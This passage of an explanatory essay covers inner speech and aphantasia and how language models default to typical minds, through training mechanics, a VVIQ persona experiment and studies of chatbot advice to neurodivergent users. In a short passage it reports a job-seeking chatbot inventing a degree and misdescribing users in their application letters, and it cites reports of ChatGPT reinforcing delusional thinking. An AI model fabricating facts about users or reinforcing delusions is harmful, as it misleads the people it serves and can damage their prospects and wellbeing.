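An earlier study that also used a pager found inner talk in 75% of reports. Hurlburt and colleagues blame its method. Participants had no training, and they described all their thoughts from the latest back to the earliest they could remember well, so inner speech could count even if it had stopped before the signal. They might also have mistaken wordless thoughts for speech, as Hurlburt's own participants often do at first. This explanation is plausible, but training could also influence reports, because participants who learn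 from an interviewer that thoughts can be wordless may become readier to report wordless thoughts.

Popular writing also contains the opposite error, that about half of people have no inner monologue. The idea that many people lack one spread widely online in early 2020 and goes back to Hurlburt's research. But his best-known figures are percentages of moments, not of people, and he told Popular Science there is no definitive data on how many people have an inner monologue.

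A percentage of moments cannot be converted into a percentage of people. If 100 people each talked to themselves in a quarter of their sampled moments, the pooled figure would be 25%, even though all of them have an inner voice. The figure would also be 25% if 25 people talked to themselves constantly and the other 75 never did. The claim about half of people probably began as a misreading of numbers like these.

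The training text includes confident statements that everyone has a constant inner voice and others that half of people have none. Which of them a model repeats may depend on the question. "How can I quiet my inner voice?" presupposes an inner voice and may lead the model to repeat the first claim, while "Is it true that some people have no inner monologue?" may lead it to repeat the second, which is inflated.

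### Traces of imagery in writing

People's mental imagery may affect their choice of words even when they aren't writing about their own minds. Chkhaidze, Reeder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond vividness*, looked for such effects in data from an online experiment. Participants watched a screen alternate rapidly between red and black for about ten minutes, which makes most people see things that aren't there. They then rated their imagery from 0 (none) to 10 (as vivid as real perception) and described what they had seen. The researchers analysed 4,365 English descriptions. Many participants joined after reading about the flicker in the news, and people with very weak or very strong imagery were well represented.

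People with weak imagery wrote more about lines, patterns and flashes of colour, while those with strong imagery wrote more about faces, moving hallways, forests and city skylines. Even participants who reported no mental imagery described seeing something.

Chkhaidze and colleagues used existing ratings of about 40,000 English words to measure how sensory the language was. Volunteers had judged how strongly each word is connected with the senses and with body movements, so "thunder" scores high for hearing and "velvet" for touch. Among the 4,057 descriptions with enough rated words, more sensory language went with more vivid imagery, by about a third of a point on the imagery scale for each standard deviation of sensory strength, after allowing for the length of the description. People with stronger imagery also wrote more.

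The researchers then tested whether language models represent these differences. They averaged a model's numerical representations of the descriptions at each of the eleven imagery ratings, and checked whether ratings that were further apart had averages that were further apart. Among models trained only on text, the correlation was 0.67 for BERT, an early language model, 0.40 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for RoBERTa. Two models trained on pictures with captions had higher correlations, 0.76 and 0.71, but a third had almost none, at 0.03.

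Even old, small models can therefore detect differences in writing that correlate with imagery. But these correlations compare averages over large groups, and the differences between individuals were much less clear. The topics people wrote about explained only about 5% of the variation in their imagery ratings. A program could use those topics to identify people with weak or strong imagery somewhat better than chance, but not people with moderate imagery.

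The participants may also have been describing different hallucinations, so the study does not show that people with different imagery would describe the same scene differently. One of Galton's respondents, who came 89th out of 100 for vividness, called his image dim and indistinct, yet he listed the herrings, the chickens, the colour of the marmalade and the "faint green plates with stiff pink flowers". From that list, a reader or a model would probably assume he had excellent imagery.

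### From predicting text to choosing an answer

In pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is large when the model treated that token as nearly impossible.

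This penalty encourages a model to keep minority accounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a training set contains many passages beginning "When I think of my mother's face", of which 96% go on to describe a picture and 4% say that no picture comes. If the model gives the picture a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.96 ln q − 0.04 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.17, when q is exactly 0.96. Raising q to 0.999 would make the model's predictions slightly better on the common passages but far worse on the rare ones, and the average penalty would rise to about 0.28. An ideal predictor therefore gives the minority account the same probability as its share of the passages.

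How often text describes an experience can be very different from the share of people who have it. Someone who posts about aphantasia every week contributes more text about it than someone who has never noticed that they have it. The rate also varies with the kind of writing. Forum discussions of aphantasia contain many accounts of life without mental imagery, while guided relaxation scripts may contain hardly any. When an anxious user asks how to calm down, the request is probably closer to the scripts.

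Real training may also fall short of this ideal. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review research on whether models reduce human variety. They argue that training favours frequent patterns that generalise easily and smooths over rarer ones, so models exaggerate imbalances already in the text.

A model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities gives the account without a picture 4% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely answer never gives it. Developers can also set a "temperature" between these extremes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which reduces the minority account from 4% to about 0.2%. Real models choose one token at a time rather than a whole account, so the exact effect on complete answers is harder to calculate,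 but low temperatures generally favour common answers.

Sampling in proportion would do little to help users without mental imagery. If a model randomly gave advice that didn't rely on imagery in 4% of its answers, a user with aphantasia would get that advice 4% of the time, the same as everyone else. Variety across answers helps only if users get the answers that suit them, or if a single answer offers more than one method.

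### What preference training adds

Preference training starts from a reference model, which can already write usable answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the reference model.

An invented example shows how this can turn a majority preference into a near-universal answer. Suppose a model can respond to an anxious user in two ways, by telling them to picture a beach or by telling them to breathe slowly and count. Raters prefer the beach 9 to 1. The usual formula for fitting the rewards is

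P(raters prefer beach) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward for beach − reward for counting))).

Setting the probability to 0.9 makes the difference between the two rewards equal to ln(0.9/0.1), or ln 9, which is about 2.2. The best trade-off between a high reward and closeness to the reference model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A smaller β lets training move the model further away to increase reward. If the rewards differ by ln 9, training multiplies the reference model's odds of suggesting the beach by 9^(1/β).

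| β | Beach advice, if the reference model gave it 50% of the time | Beach advice, if the reference model gave it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' 9-to-1 split. At β = 0.5, the counting advice falls from 10% of answers to 1.2%, although the raters' preferences are unchanged. If the reference model already favoured the beach, even β = 1 exaggerates the raters' preference, because the majority influences the model twice, once as writers of its training text and once as raters. Real training only approximates this formula, and developers choose β to suit the scale of their rewards, so the table cannot be used to predict how often any particular chatbot mentions beaches.

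A single reward also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for a 9-to-1 split. One rater in ten may have no mental images and find the beach answer useless, or all the raters may like both answers and occasionally choose the counting one. The reward difference is ln 9 in both cases, but in the first, the popular answer will not help some of the raters.

Researchers call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". Raters could cause something similar without preferring imagery if they have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to favour whatever sounds familiar. Suppose two answers are equally useful, the reference model gives the more familiar one 80% of the time, and the raters' bias is strong enough to square the odds. Training on their ratings would then raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, and the familiar answer would appear 94% of the time. This example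 illustrates the effect of such a bias, but does not measure how strong the bias is when raters judge advice about imagery.

Sourati and colleagues review more direct evidence that models give less varied answers than people do. In one study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about values and morality a thousand times, at a temperature of 1 to encourage variety. The answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. Other studies found that college application essays written by models closely resembled one another, and that higher temperatures and instructions to write as different people did not fix this. Sourati and colleagues also cite findings that reinforcement learning, the method behind much preference training, reduces variety of style and expression.

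Sourati and colleagues cite further work in which texts polished by models gave weaker clues to the writers' personality, age, gender and politics. If polishing also removes the faint traces of imagery that Chkhaidze and colleagues found, the writing of people with unusual imagery will become harder to tell apart from everyone else's. Future models will learn partly from these polished texts, and Sourati and colleagues worry that the loss of variety could reinforce itself.

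This evidence supports the general mechanism better than its application to inner experience. The review is an opinion article about language, viewpoints and reasoning, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a model can write in a narrow style and still give varied advice. Sourati and colleagues also accept that pretraining remains the main influence on a model's behaviour after preference training. If so, the people who wrote the training text may be responsible for more of a model's default assumptions than the people who rated its answers.

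*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on preference training, which the researchers say teaches models the majority's norms. They asked ten fairly small models to rewrite Reddit sentences about autism, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. They report that most models wrote nearly the same thing both times.

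But much of this similarity came from models that failed at the task. Some wrote headings or described the task, and one often left the autistic version blank. Rizvi and colleagues also didn't compare the same models before and after preference training, so their results cannot show that the training caused the problem. Their study was about autism, not mental imagery.

### Models also know about aphantasia

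Training text includes a great deal about the minority, which is the strongest reason to doubt that training leaves models with only the majority's view. Over a million people have taken the VVIQ online, according to Phillips, and scientists, journalists and people with aphantasia have written about it at length. Current chatbots give a reasonable definition of aphantasia when asked.

Text prediction also lets a model use this knowledge, because the probabilities depend on all the preceding text. After "I have aphantasia, so when I think of my mother's face", a description of a vivid picture becomes unlikely, however common it is elsewhere. Preference training can reflect the difference too. The 9 to 1 preference for the beach applies only when the user has not mentioned their imagery, and raters who see that the user has aphantasia may no longer share it.

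This is a good objection to the idea that models cannot represent unusual minds, but it is less effective against the idea that they assume typical ones by default, because a user who has never heard of aphantasia will not mention it. Scholz notes that many people with aphantasia go for decades without noticing that they can't visualise, and think that talk of mental images is metaphorical. Like Galton's correspondent, they may read "picture a calm beach" as a figure of speech, try to think about beaches, and wonder why it doesn't calm them. The model could explain why, but aphantasia hasn't come up in the conversation.

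Even when a prompt says that someone belongs to a minority, the model may not describe that minority well. Sourati and colleagues report that models told to answer as members of a particular group often give the group's average view, a socially acceptable one or an outsider's stereotype. When asked what someone with impaired vision thinks about immigration, one model had the person begin by mentioning that they couldn't visually observe the US-Mexican border. The model used the detail about the person's eyesight, though it hardly mattered to the question.

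A model with no information about a user can often reasonably start from the majority's experience. Researchers have begun to measure how models answer questions about imagery, which can show whether models go further and describe imagination as more vivid than it is for most people.

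## How vivid an imagination do models describe by default?

The most direct evidence comes from *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents*, in which Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) gave language models the VVIQ-2, the 32-question version of the VVIQ imagery questionnaire. When the instructions didn't mention imagery, the models answered like people who see fairly clear mental images. Ranjan and Odegaard took this as a sign that models default to vivid imagination, but other researchers' data suggest that people score about the same as the models did.

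### The questionnaire experiment

The VVIQ-2 that Ranjan and Odegaard used asks four questions about each of eight scenes, including a railway station. Total scores can range from 32 to 160.

The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes, two versions of those models that Google had adapted to run on smaller computers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Each model answered as 200 invented people based on personality descriptions from an existing dataset.

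Every persona took the test under five conditions. In four, the prompt described the person's imagery as aphantasia, hypophantasia, typical or hyperphantasia, and in the fifth it didn't mention imagery. Ranjan and Odegaard also ran everything twice, once with the model rating each question in isolation and once with its earlier answers still in the conversation. In total, the six models completed 12,000 questionnaires, 2,400 for each condition.

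| What the prompt said about imagery | Mean total (32 to 160) | Mean rating per question (1 to 5) | Equivalent on the 16-question VVIQ (16 to 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 43.2 | 1.35 | 21.6 |
| Hypophantasia | about 67 | about 2.1 | about 34 |
| Typical imagery | 107.8 | 3.37 | 53.9 |
| Nothing | 114.6 | 3.58 | 57.3 |
| Hyperphantasia | 141.3 | 4.42 | 70.7 |

Ranjan and Odegaard do not state the hypophantasia average, but readers can calculate it from the other averages because every condition had the same number of runs.

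The models clearly responded to the descriptions but fell short of the extremes. When playing someone with aphantasia, they averaged 11 points above the 32 that a person with no voluntary images would score, so they must have reported at least dim images for some questions. Their average for hyperphantasia was 70.7 on the 16-question scale, below the 75 that researchers usually require. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a stray answer at the end of a scale can only move the average towards the middle.

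The condition with no information about imagery provides the most direct evidence of a default assumption. Its prompt gave a few facts about an invented person, such as their hobbies, and the model had to supply the vividness of that person's mental images itself. In the other four conditions, the model could take its answer from the prompt.

The models rated these people's images about a fifth of a point higher per question than those of people with "typical imagery". Ranjan and Odegaard concluded from this result that models default to vivid imagination.

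### How the default compares with people

That conclusion is based only on comparing the models' own outputs. Their default is more vivid than what they produce for "typical imagery", but they may be wrong about what is typical. To find out whether the default is too vivid, we need to know how people score.

Ranjan and Odegaard gave the same questionnaire to people in Florida and used existing data from Poland, but they plotted the average totals without giving the numbers. The best available benchmark is the pooled sample of 9,063 people from Wright and colleagues. Its median score on the 16-question VVIQ was 57, and the middle half of people scored between 49 and 65. The median is equivalent to 3.56 per question, almost exactly the models' 3.58.

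Smaller samples give similar figures. The average was also 57 in the Hungarian study *Neurodiversity in mental simulation*, and 55.8 among the 100 people in *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), which compared them with language models on a different task. The models' score for "typical imagery", 53.9, is lower than all of these. So the models' default seems about right, but their idea of typical imagery seems slightly too faint. Perhaps they associate "typical" with the middle option on the scale, "moderately clear and vivid", although the typical person scores somewhat above it.

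This comparison is approximate, because the two questionnaires have different numbers of scenes, and Wright and colleagues report a median while Ranjan and Odegaard report a mean. The models' default could be much more vivid than most people's imagery only if these differences hid a large gap, and there is no evidence of one in the published numbers.

Ranjan and Odegaard found that every model's distribution of totals differed from every human group's. But for that test they combined runs from all five conditions, choosing runs to resemble the human scores as closely as possible, so the result doesn't show whether the default alone is too high.

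The default may also have little to do with imagery, since some models might favour threes and fours on any five-point scale. Ranjan and Odegaard found a similar pattern on a second questionnaire, which uses a scale from 0 to 10 and also covers imagined sounds, smells, tastes, touch, bodily sensations and emotions. But that questionnaire also measures vividness, so the result can't rule out a general preference for fairly high ratings. Asking the same personas unrelated questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

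The models also differed from one another, with average totals across all five conditions ranging from 88.3 for the smallest Gemma to 107.1 for Llama 4. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that larger models report more vivid images, but six models from two families are too few to establish this, especially when four of them are variants of two. Llama 4's high average could also mean either that its default is more vivid or that it is worse at playing people with faint imagery.

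### Which answers go together

A model could match people's average rating and still get the pattern of their answers wrong. People with vivid imagery tend to give high ratings throughout the questionnaire, and their answers about the same scene are also linked. Someone who sees the station's entrance unusually clearly will probably see its other details clearly too, perhaps because they are thinking of a station they know.

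In *Measuring the Subjective Signal Strength*, Atashrooz, Mirzai and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 630 Persian speakers. A single overall level of vividness for each person did not adequately explain the answers. The fit became very good when they also allowed answers about the same scene to vary together.

Ranjan and Odegaard studied such links by drawing a network for each group of people and each model. They connected two questions if the rating of one helped to predict the rating of the other, after allowing for the remaining 30 questions. They then added up each question's connections to measure how central it was. If two groups organise their answers similarly, the same questions should be central in both networks.

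The median correlation in how central the questions were was 0.66 between human groups, but only 0.13 between models and people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because some of the groups overlapped. For example, the correlation was 0.999 between all the Polish participants and a group made up of those same people and the Floridians. Between groups with no members in common, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. The highest correlation for any model was 0.55, within that range, but most were far lower.

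The researchers also used a program to group closely connected questions into clusters. The human networks had between four and six clusters, which largely followed the scenes. In Florida, the four questions about a scene always fell into the same cluster. When models rated each question in isolation, all 32 questions fell into a single cluster for five of the six models. These models' ratings depended on how vivid the persona's imagery was in general, with no sign of grouping by scene.

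This comparison is rather unfair, because the people answered the questions in order and could keep the same station in mind throughout, which a model without access to its other answers cannot do. The runs that kept earlier answers in the conversation are a better test. In these, four of the six models did produce four or five clusters, but the clusters matched the human ones poorly. For instance, one of the larger Gemma models put the first questions about six different scenes into a cluster of their own. First questions are often about a scene's overall shape or appearance, so the model may have been responding to similar wording, while people respond to a particular imagined place.

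An earlier conference poster by the same researchers, *Visual Imagination Networks in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), reports much the same contrast. The questions about each of the eight scenes clustered together in 1,776 people's answers, but only very loosely in the models' answers.

Ranjan and Odegaard attribute the difference to memory and bodily experience, which people draw on when they imagine a scene and which models cannot get from text alone. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't test their explanation against simpler ones. For example, the simulated groups mixed personas with very different instructions, which would tend to make all the ratings rise and fall together. The networks do show that these models can imitate people's average vividness without reproducing the finer pattern of their answers, so researchers should be wary of using simulated participants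 to study imagery.

### What the ratings leave open

In this experiment, the models were playing invented people. A model that gives a persona a 4 for how clearly it sees a shop front might assume something different about a real user who asks for help. It might even give the persona an average rating and then recommend visualisation to everyone, because relaxation scripts do. The questionnaire measures how models describe imagination, so only an experiment on advice can show what they assume about users when advising them.

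The models are also old by the standards of the field. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and the others came out in the spring of 2025. Ranjan and Odegaard did not test any of the GPT, Claude or Gemini models that most people use. They say the most pressing next step is to test models trained on images as well as text. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether current chatbots have the same default.

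### Do simulated people differ as much as real ones?

A default that matches the average can still describe many individuals poorly. If a model gave every persona a score of 57, its average would be exactly right, but it would never describe anyone with aphantasia.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much the default varied. Ranjan and Odegaard report a 95% confidence interval of 114.0 to 115.2 for the average score without information about imagery. If they treated all 2,400 runs as independent observations, the standard deviation was about 15 points, or 7.5 on the 16-question scale. Scores in the pooled human sample were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 12 on that scale if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

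With a spread this narrow, and again assuming a bell curve, fewer than one simulated person in a thousand would score 32 or less, compared with 4.2% of real people. The estimated spread of 7.5 also includes differences between the six models, so the spread within any one model was probably smaller. This calculation depends on several assumptions, but it suggests that by default the models get the average about right and describe far too few people with faint imagery or none.

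Researchers have found the same narrowness in another kind of inner experience. In *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could rate emotional pictures as particular people would. They took 78 participants from an earlier study who had rated photographs from 1 to 7, either for pleasantness or for how strongly the pictures aroused emotion. For each participant, they told GPT-4o to be someone of the same age, gender, race, education, income and politics, and asked it to rate the same photographs.

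Averaged over participants, the model's ratings agreed well with the human ones (r = 0.8). The model was less accurate at matching the individual it was imitating, with a median correlation of 0.71 for pleasantness and only 0.44 for arousal. Averages are easier to match because individual quirks cancel out. People's ratings are also somewhat inconsistent, so even an excellent imitation of one person would not reach a correlation of 1.

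The simulated participants agreed with one another much more than the real ones did, which is a clearer sign of the problem. Adding the demographic details made them only slightly more varied.

Demographic details would probably help even less in predicting a user's mental imagery. In the survey by Wright and colleagues, imagery had no clear link to gender, education or continent, and almost none to age (r = 0.06).

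Models may do better when they have a person's own words. In a 2026 experiment, 26 adults answered 29 open-ended interview questions and completed four questionnaires about ADHD and autistic traits. GPT-4o and Qwen3 then read each interview and filled in the questionnaires as that person. Both models were more accurate than random answering, and their results were close to the participants' own on three of the questionnaires. They were less accurate on the fourth, particularly on its questions about attention to detail.

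Random answers are an easy standard to beat, 26 people is a small sample, and the experiment did not cover mental images. Still, the result fits with the large effect of the imagery descriptions in Ranjan and Odegaard's experiment, where the models' average total rose by 98 points between aphantasia and hyperphantasia. Models can represent unusual minds when the prompt describes them, but they seem to produce very few unprompted.

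### Solving an imagery task without images

How a model describes other people's imagery is separate from what the model itself can do. McCarty and Morales tested models on a task that psychologists have used as evidence that people think in pictures. In one example, the participant imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a capital J to the bottom centre, and says what the result looks like (an umbrella).

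The psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published this kind of task in 1989. McCarty and Morales used 60 puzzles, including 48 new ones they wrote so that models could not have seen those answers in training. They scored each answer out of 5 and gave the same puzzles to 100 people.

| Participant | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
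| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro did reliably better than people. McCarty and Morales also count o3 as better than people, though its lead (p = 0.0067) does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0028 they set to account for making many comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did not differ significantly from people. All the open-weight models did worse than people, and Qwen 3 did worst.

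The best models did not seem to rely on pictures. When the researchers had o3 generate an image at each step and take it into account, its average score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. More reasoning in text raised GPT-5's score from 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.35 at its highest. The image result is less informative, because image generators often make mistakes when combining shapes, and a wrong drawing could have misled the model.

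McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. A model might work entirely with descriptions, much as a person could work out the umbrella by noting that a D on its side looks like a dome and a J looks like a hooked handle. It might work with descriptions but also draw on what it learned from pictures in training. Or it might form something like a picture internally. They think language alone may be enough, but they can't rule out the other two, partly because the companies behind the best models don't disclose how they built them.

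If the models solved these puzzles without mental pictures, they are a counterexample to the premise behind the visualiser's fallacy, at least for this task. Solving such puzzles would then not prove that people with aphantasia have unconscious pictures.

But it would not follow that people with aphantasia solve them in words. They might find the umbrella with spatial imagery, as Phillips would expect, or with unconscious images, and the models' success is compatible with both. The human data don't help much, because only one of the 100 participants had aphantasia and three others had low imagery. Across the whole group, people with higher VVIQ scores did no better at the puzzles, and if anything slightly worse.

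People gave some version of "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did, even on the hardest puzzles. A model that guesses a shape it cannot work out may also guess what a user's mind is like instead of asking.

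## Does advice from models presume a typical mind, and whom does it fail?

There is fairly good evidence that exercises built on mental images, such as picturing a beach, don't work for some people, but hardly any on how often language models recommend them. The problem will affect few users if chatbots seldom suggest these exercises or if nearly everyone can use them.

The simplest way to measure how often models' advice presumes a typical mind would be to ask several chatbots for relaxation scripts, memory techniques and study tips, and count how many answers depend on forming mental images, talking to oneself or reliving the past. None of the studies below did this. The closest evidence comes from autistic users and people with ADHD, and much of it concerns advice on dealing with other people.

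### Complaints about neurotypical answers

For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 Reddit communities for posts and comments from November 2022 to January 2024 that mentioned AI or chatbots. Only the communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia had enough material to analyse, which left 27 communities and about 55,000 entries. The researchers read 1,653 of these entries and sorted them by theme.

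Some users found ChatGPT's answers too neurotypical, meaning suited to people who are not neurodivergent. One person with ADHD wrote that the answers didn't capture their thought process, so they had to prompt it many times. Another blamed the training text, which comes from the internet and therefore reflects the majority's view.

Such complaints were rare, making up about 1.3% of the autism entries, 1.7% of the ADHD entries, and almost none of the entries from the other two groups. By comparison, 35% of the autism entries were about using a model for help with communication, and 28% were about using one for emotional well-being.

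These percentages don't measure how often the answers were unsuitable, because many entries were about something else and a user who gets bad advice may blame themselves or their wording. The category was also broad enough to include annoyance at ChatGPT's reluctance to discuss autism in negative terms, which has more to do with content rules than with assumptions about how people think.

Many of the users were enthusiastic. One autistic person called ChatGPT their "Human to Autist" translator. Someone with ADHD had seen three therapists who made them feel like a "broken alien", and thought ChatGPT was much better than a bad therapist. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits in 3,984 social media posts by autistic people, who used ChatGPT to get started on tasks, calm down and interpret what others meant. Some recognised themselves in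 its way of writing, and one concluded that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI". But Ma and colleagues also found that ChatGPT could reinforce delusional thinking and erase users' authentic identity.

All of these people chose to post, so their praise and complaints don't show how common these experiences are. But they do show that a user can find a model helpful and still think it writes for somebody else.

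### The job coach's objection

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic people put questions about their own difficulties at work to GPT-4 and to a graduate student with three years of work experience. The participants believed both were chatbots. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it higher for how well it understood them (6.05 against 4.75) and how helpful it was (5.75 against 4.2).

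A professional counsellor and job coach who works with neurodivergent people then spent two and a half hours going through the conversations. She liked the idea of help that is available whenever someone needs it. But she noticed that the model made ungrounded assumptions and tended to assume that the user was neurotypical, and she worried that participants were accepting advice that could harm them. Global Neurology Academy gives an example from the study in which a participant asked how to make friends and the model suggested walking up to people and talking to them.

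Like the beach exercise, this advice requires someone to solve a problem by doing the thing they find difficult. A confident person could follow it easily but would be less likely to ask for it.

It is hard to say whether the coach or the participants judged the answers better. The participants rated the advice minutes after reading it, before they could try it at work, so their ratings measure how good it sounded. Several of them had also complained that the help they got elsewhere ignored their needs, so GPT-4 may have seemed good by comparison. The coach had professional experience, but she was only one person and could have been wrong about what the 11 participants would find useful.

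The system prompt instructed GPT-4 to give clear, short answers in a style suitable for the workplace, and did not mention autism. GPT-4 therefore had little basis for tailoring its advice to an autistic person unless the participant brought up autism.

*Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* describes an error that comes closer to a claim about someone's mind. A job-seeking chatbot wrote application letters in which neurodivergent users "thrive in fast-paced environments", a kind of workplace that many of them specifically avoid. The chatbot had detailed profiles of these users, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the error. It also credited one user with a graphic design degree they didn't have, so some of its errors probably came from fabrication rather than an assumption about the typical worker.

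### From social advice to mental images

The evidence on autism applies to aphantasia only by analogy, and the analogy could fail. Assuming that users are comfortable approaching strangers concerns social and communicative norms, while assuming that they can picture a beach concerns inner experience. A chatbot might give autistic users poor social advice and still offer anxious users a breathing exercise before anything that involves visualization.

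The analogy is worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, models learn about calming down and making friends from the same sort of text, written mostly by people who had a typical reader in mind. Second, the professional literature on mental health relies heavily on imagery. *Behind a dark curtain* (Digard, Schul and Zeman, 2026) lists depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among the conditions that therapists treat with imagery.

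People already take such problems to chatbots. In the study by Carik and colleagues, a user with ADHD who felt overwhelmed when their therapist was unavailable worked through a short exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with ChatGPT. CBT helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and some of its exercises involve picturing a situation. Another user, who could not afford therapy, practised mindfulness and used ChatGPT as a therapist. Chatbots probably give such people exercises that rely on imagery at least sometimes, but these cases don't show how often.

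The complaints that people with aphantasia post online are often about human therapists. *Things therapists got wrong* collects some from Reddit. One person wondered whether their therapist had thought that trauma was "blocking my view". Another had a therapist who was convinced that the lack of imagery came from childhood trauma and needed fixing. These are anecdotes, and people whose therapists responded well have less reason to post. The complaints are relevant because therapists' assumptions also appear in the books and articles that models learn from.

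### Therapy with and without imagery

*The Impact of Aphantasia on Mental Healthcare Experiences* (Mawtus, Renwick and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how people with aphantasia fare in therapy. Participants with aphantasia were much more likely than those with typical imagery to report that treatments involving mental images had not worked, especially CBT that relied on visual images.

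Researchers Reshanne Reeder and Bridget Mawtus surveyed 2,815 people with all levels of imagery and interviewed 22 who had aphantasia, as they report in Aphantasia Network's *Mental Health Breakthrough*. When a practitioner used visual imagery, 50% of people with aphantasia considered the therapy successful. When the practitioner had other techniques available, 72% did, about the same as for people with imagery.

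It is unclear what the 72% refers to. *Mental Health Breakthrough* attributes it to therapy that included "non-imagery techniques", which might include breathing exercises. In Aphantasia Network's *World Mental Health Day*, Reeder attributes it to CBT with "non-visual imagery techniques", which could also include imagining sounds or the feeling of warm sand. The difference matters to people who have no imagery in any of the senses, because they could do breathing exercises but couldn't imagine sounds or sensations.

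The gap of 22 percentage points also doesn't show how much dropping the imagery would help, because nobody assigned people to one kind of therapy or the other. Therapists who know many techniques may be better therapists, and those who use visual imagery may use other methods too, so the two figures don't describe cleanly separate treatments. The respondents were recalling how well their therapy had worked, and those who had since learned about aphantasia may have blamed it for a treatment that would have failed anyway. The researchers worked with the Aphantasia Network, whose members are probably more aware of such problems than most people with aphantasia.

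Half of the people without imagery said that imagery-based therapy had worked, so even taken at face value, the figures don't show that it is useless to them. The people who said this may have done other exercises in the same sessions, or been helped mostly by talking to someone. Some may have done the imagery exercises in their own way.

The last possibility has experimental support. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, the experiment on weakening a learned fear by imagining its trigger, found that people with aphantasia had the same physical responses as others but felt less fear throughout. The researchers suggest that such treatment could work for people with aphantasia and even be less stressful for them. But a fear learned in a laboratory is much milder than the fears that bring people to therapy, and the researchers say further studies must test whether the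 result holds in clinical practice.

Wright and colleagues estimated that 4.2% of people have faint or absent imagery, and wrote that this group "may conceivably" get little or no benefit from imagery exercises in CBT. Their caution seems right. *Aphantasia and psychological disorder* points out that imagery-based therapies are effective for PTSD, depression and bipolar disorder in people who have imagery, and calls for researchers to test them in people who do not. Mawtus and colleagues surveyed patients about their experiences, but did not test whether these therapies work for people without imagery.

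### Trauma without visual flashbacks

Being unable to form mental images doesn't seem to protect people from PTSD, a condition in which people relive a terrible event. In the survey, about 20% of people with aphantasia had sought help for PTSD, compared with 25% of people with imagery, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with aphantasia had far fewer intrusive images but were just as prone to sudden waves of panic or sadness.

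Aphantasia can make PTSD harder to recognise. York University's *Trauma Therapy is Challenging for Individuals with Aphantasia* (2025) describes a man, referred to as Mike, who has aphantasia and complex PTSD. He experiences terror, pain, cold sweats and shaking, often in his sleep, but sees nothing. Brie Schinkel, a social worker who has treated people with aphantasia, says they may not realise they are having a flashback.

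According to Reeder, almost 75% of the people in the survey with both aphantasia and PTSD felt that their lack of visual flashbacks had delayed or prevented the right diagnosis. Yet Mawtus and colleagues found that missed and mistaken diagnoses were no more common among people with aphantasia than among people with typical imagery. The two findings are compatible because the first is about what people with PTSD believe went wrong, while the second covers mental health conditions more generally. People with imagery also get wrong diagnoses, and may explain them differently.

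A user who asks a chatbot whether their panic attacks could be PTSD might face the same problem. If the chatbot described flashbacks only as vivid pictures of the event, the user could wrongly conclude that they had never had one. None of these studies tested what chatbots say about flashbacks.

Treatment can also be difficult for people with aphantasia. Schinkel has often used visualisation to help clients feel safe before they talk about what happened to them. In another common treatment, eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), patients recall the event while moving their eyes from side to side. One person in *Behind a dark curtain* called it useless because they "couldn't see anything". *World Mental Health Day* mentions one person with aphantasia who was helped a great deal by a version that uses tapping on the knees instead of eye movements, but a single case can't show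 whether it would help others.

Only 3% of people with aphantasia who had received an accurate diagnosis said their mental health professional properly understood aphantasia. Mike told his therapists about it and got replies such as "oh, that's neat, thanks for sharing!" Current chatbots can at least define the term, so they may well do better than the average therapist in this respect, if the user knows to mention it.

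### Witnesses who were told to picture the scene

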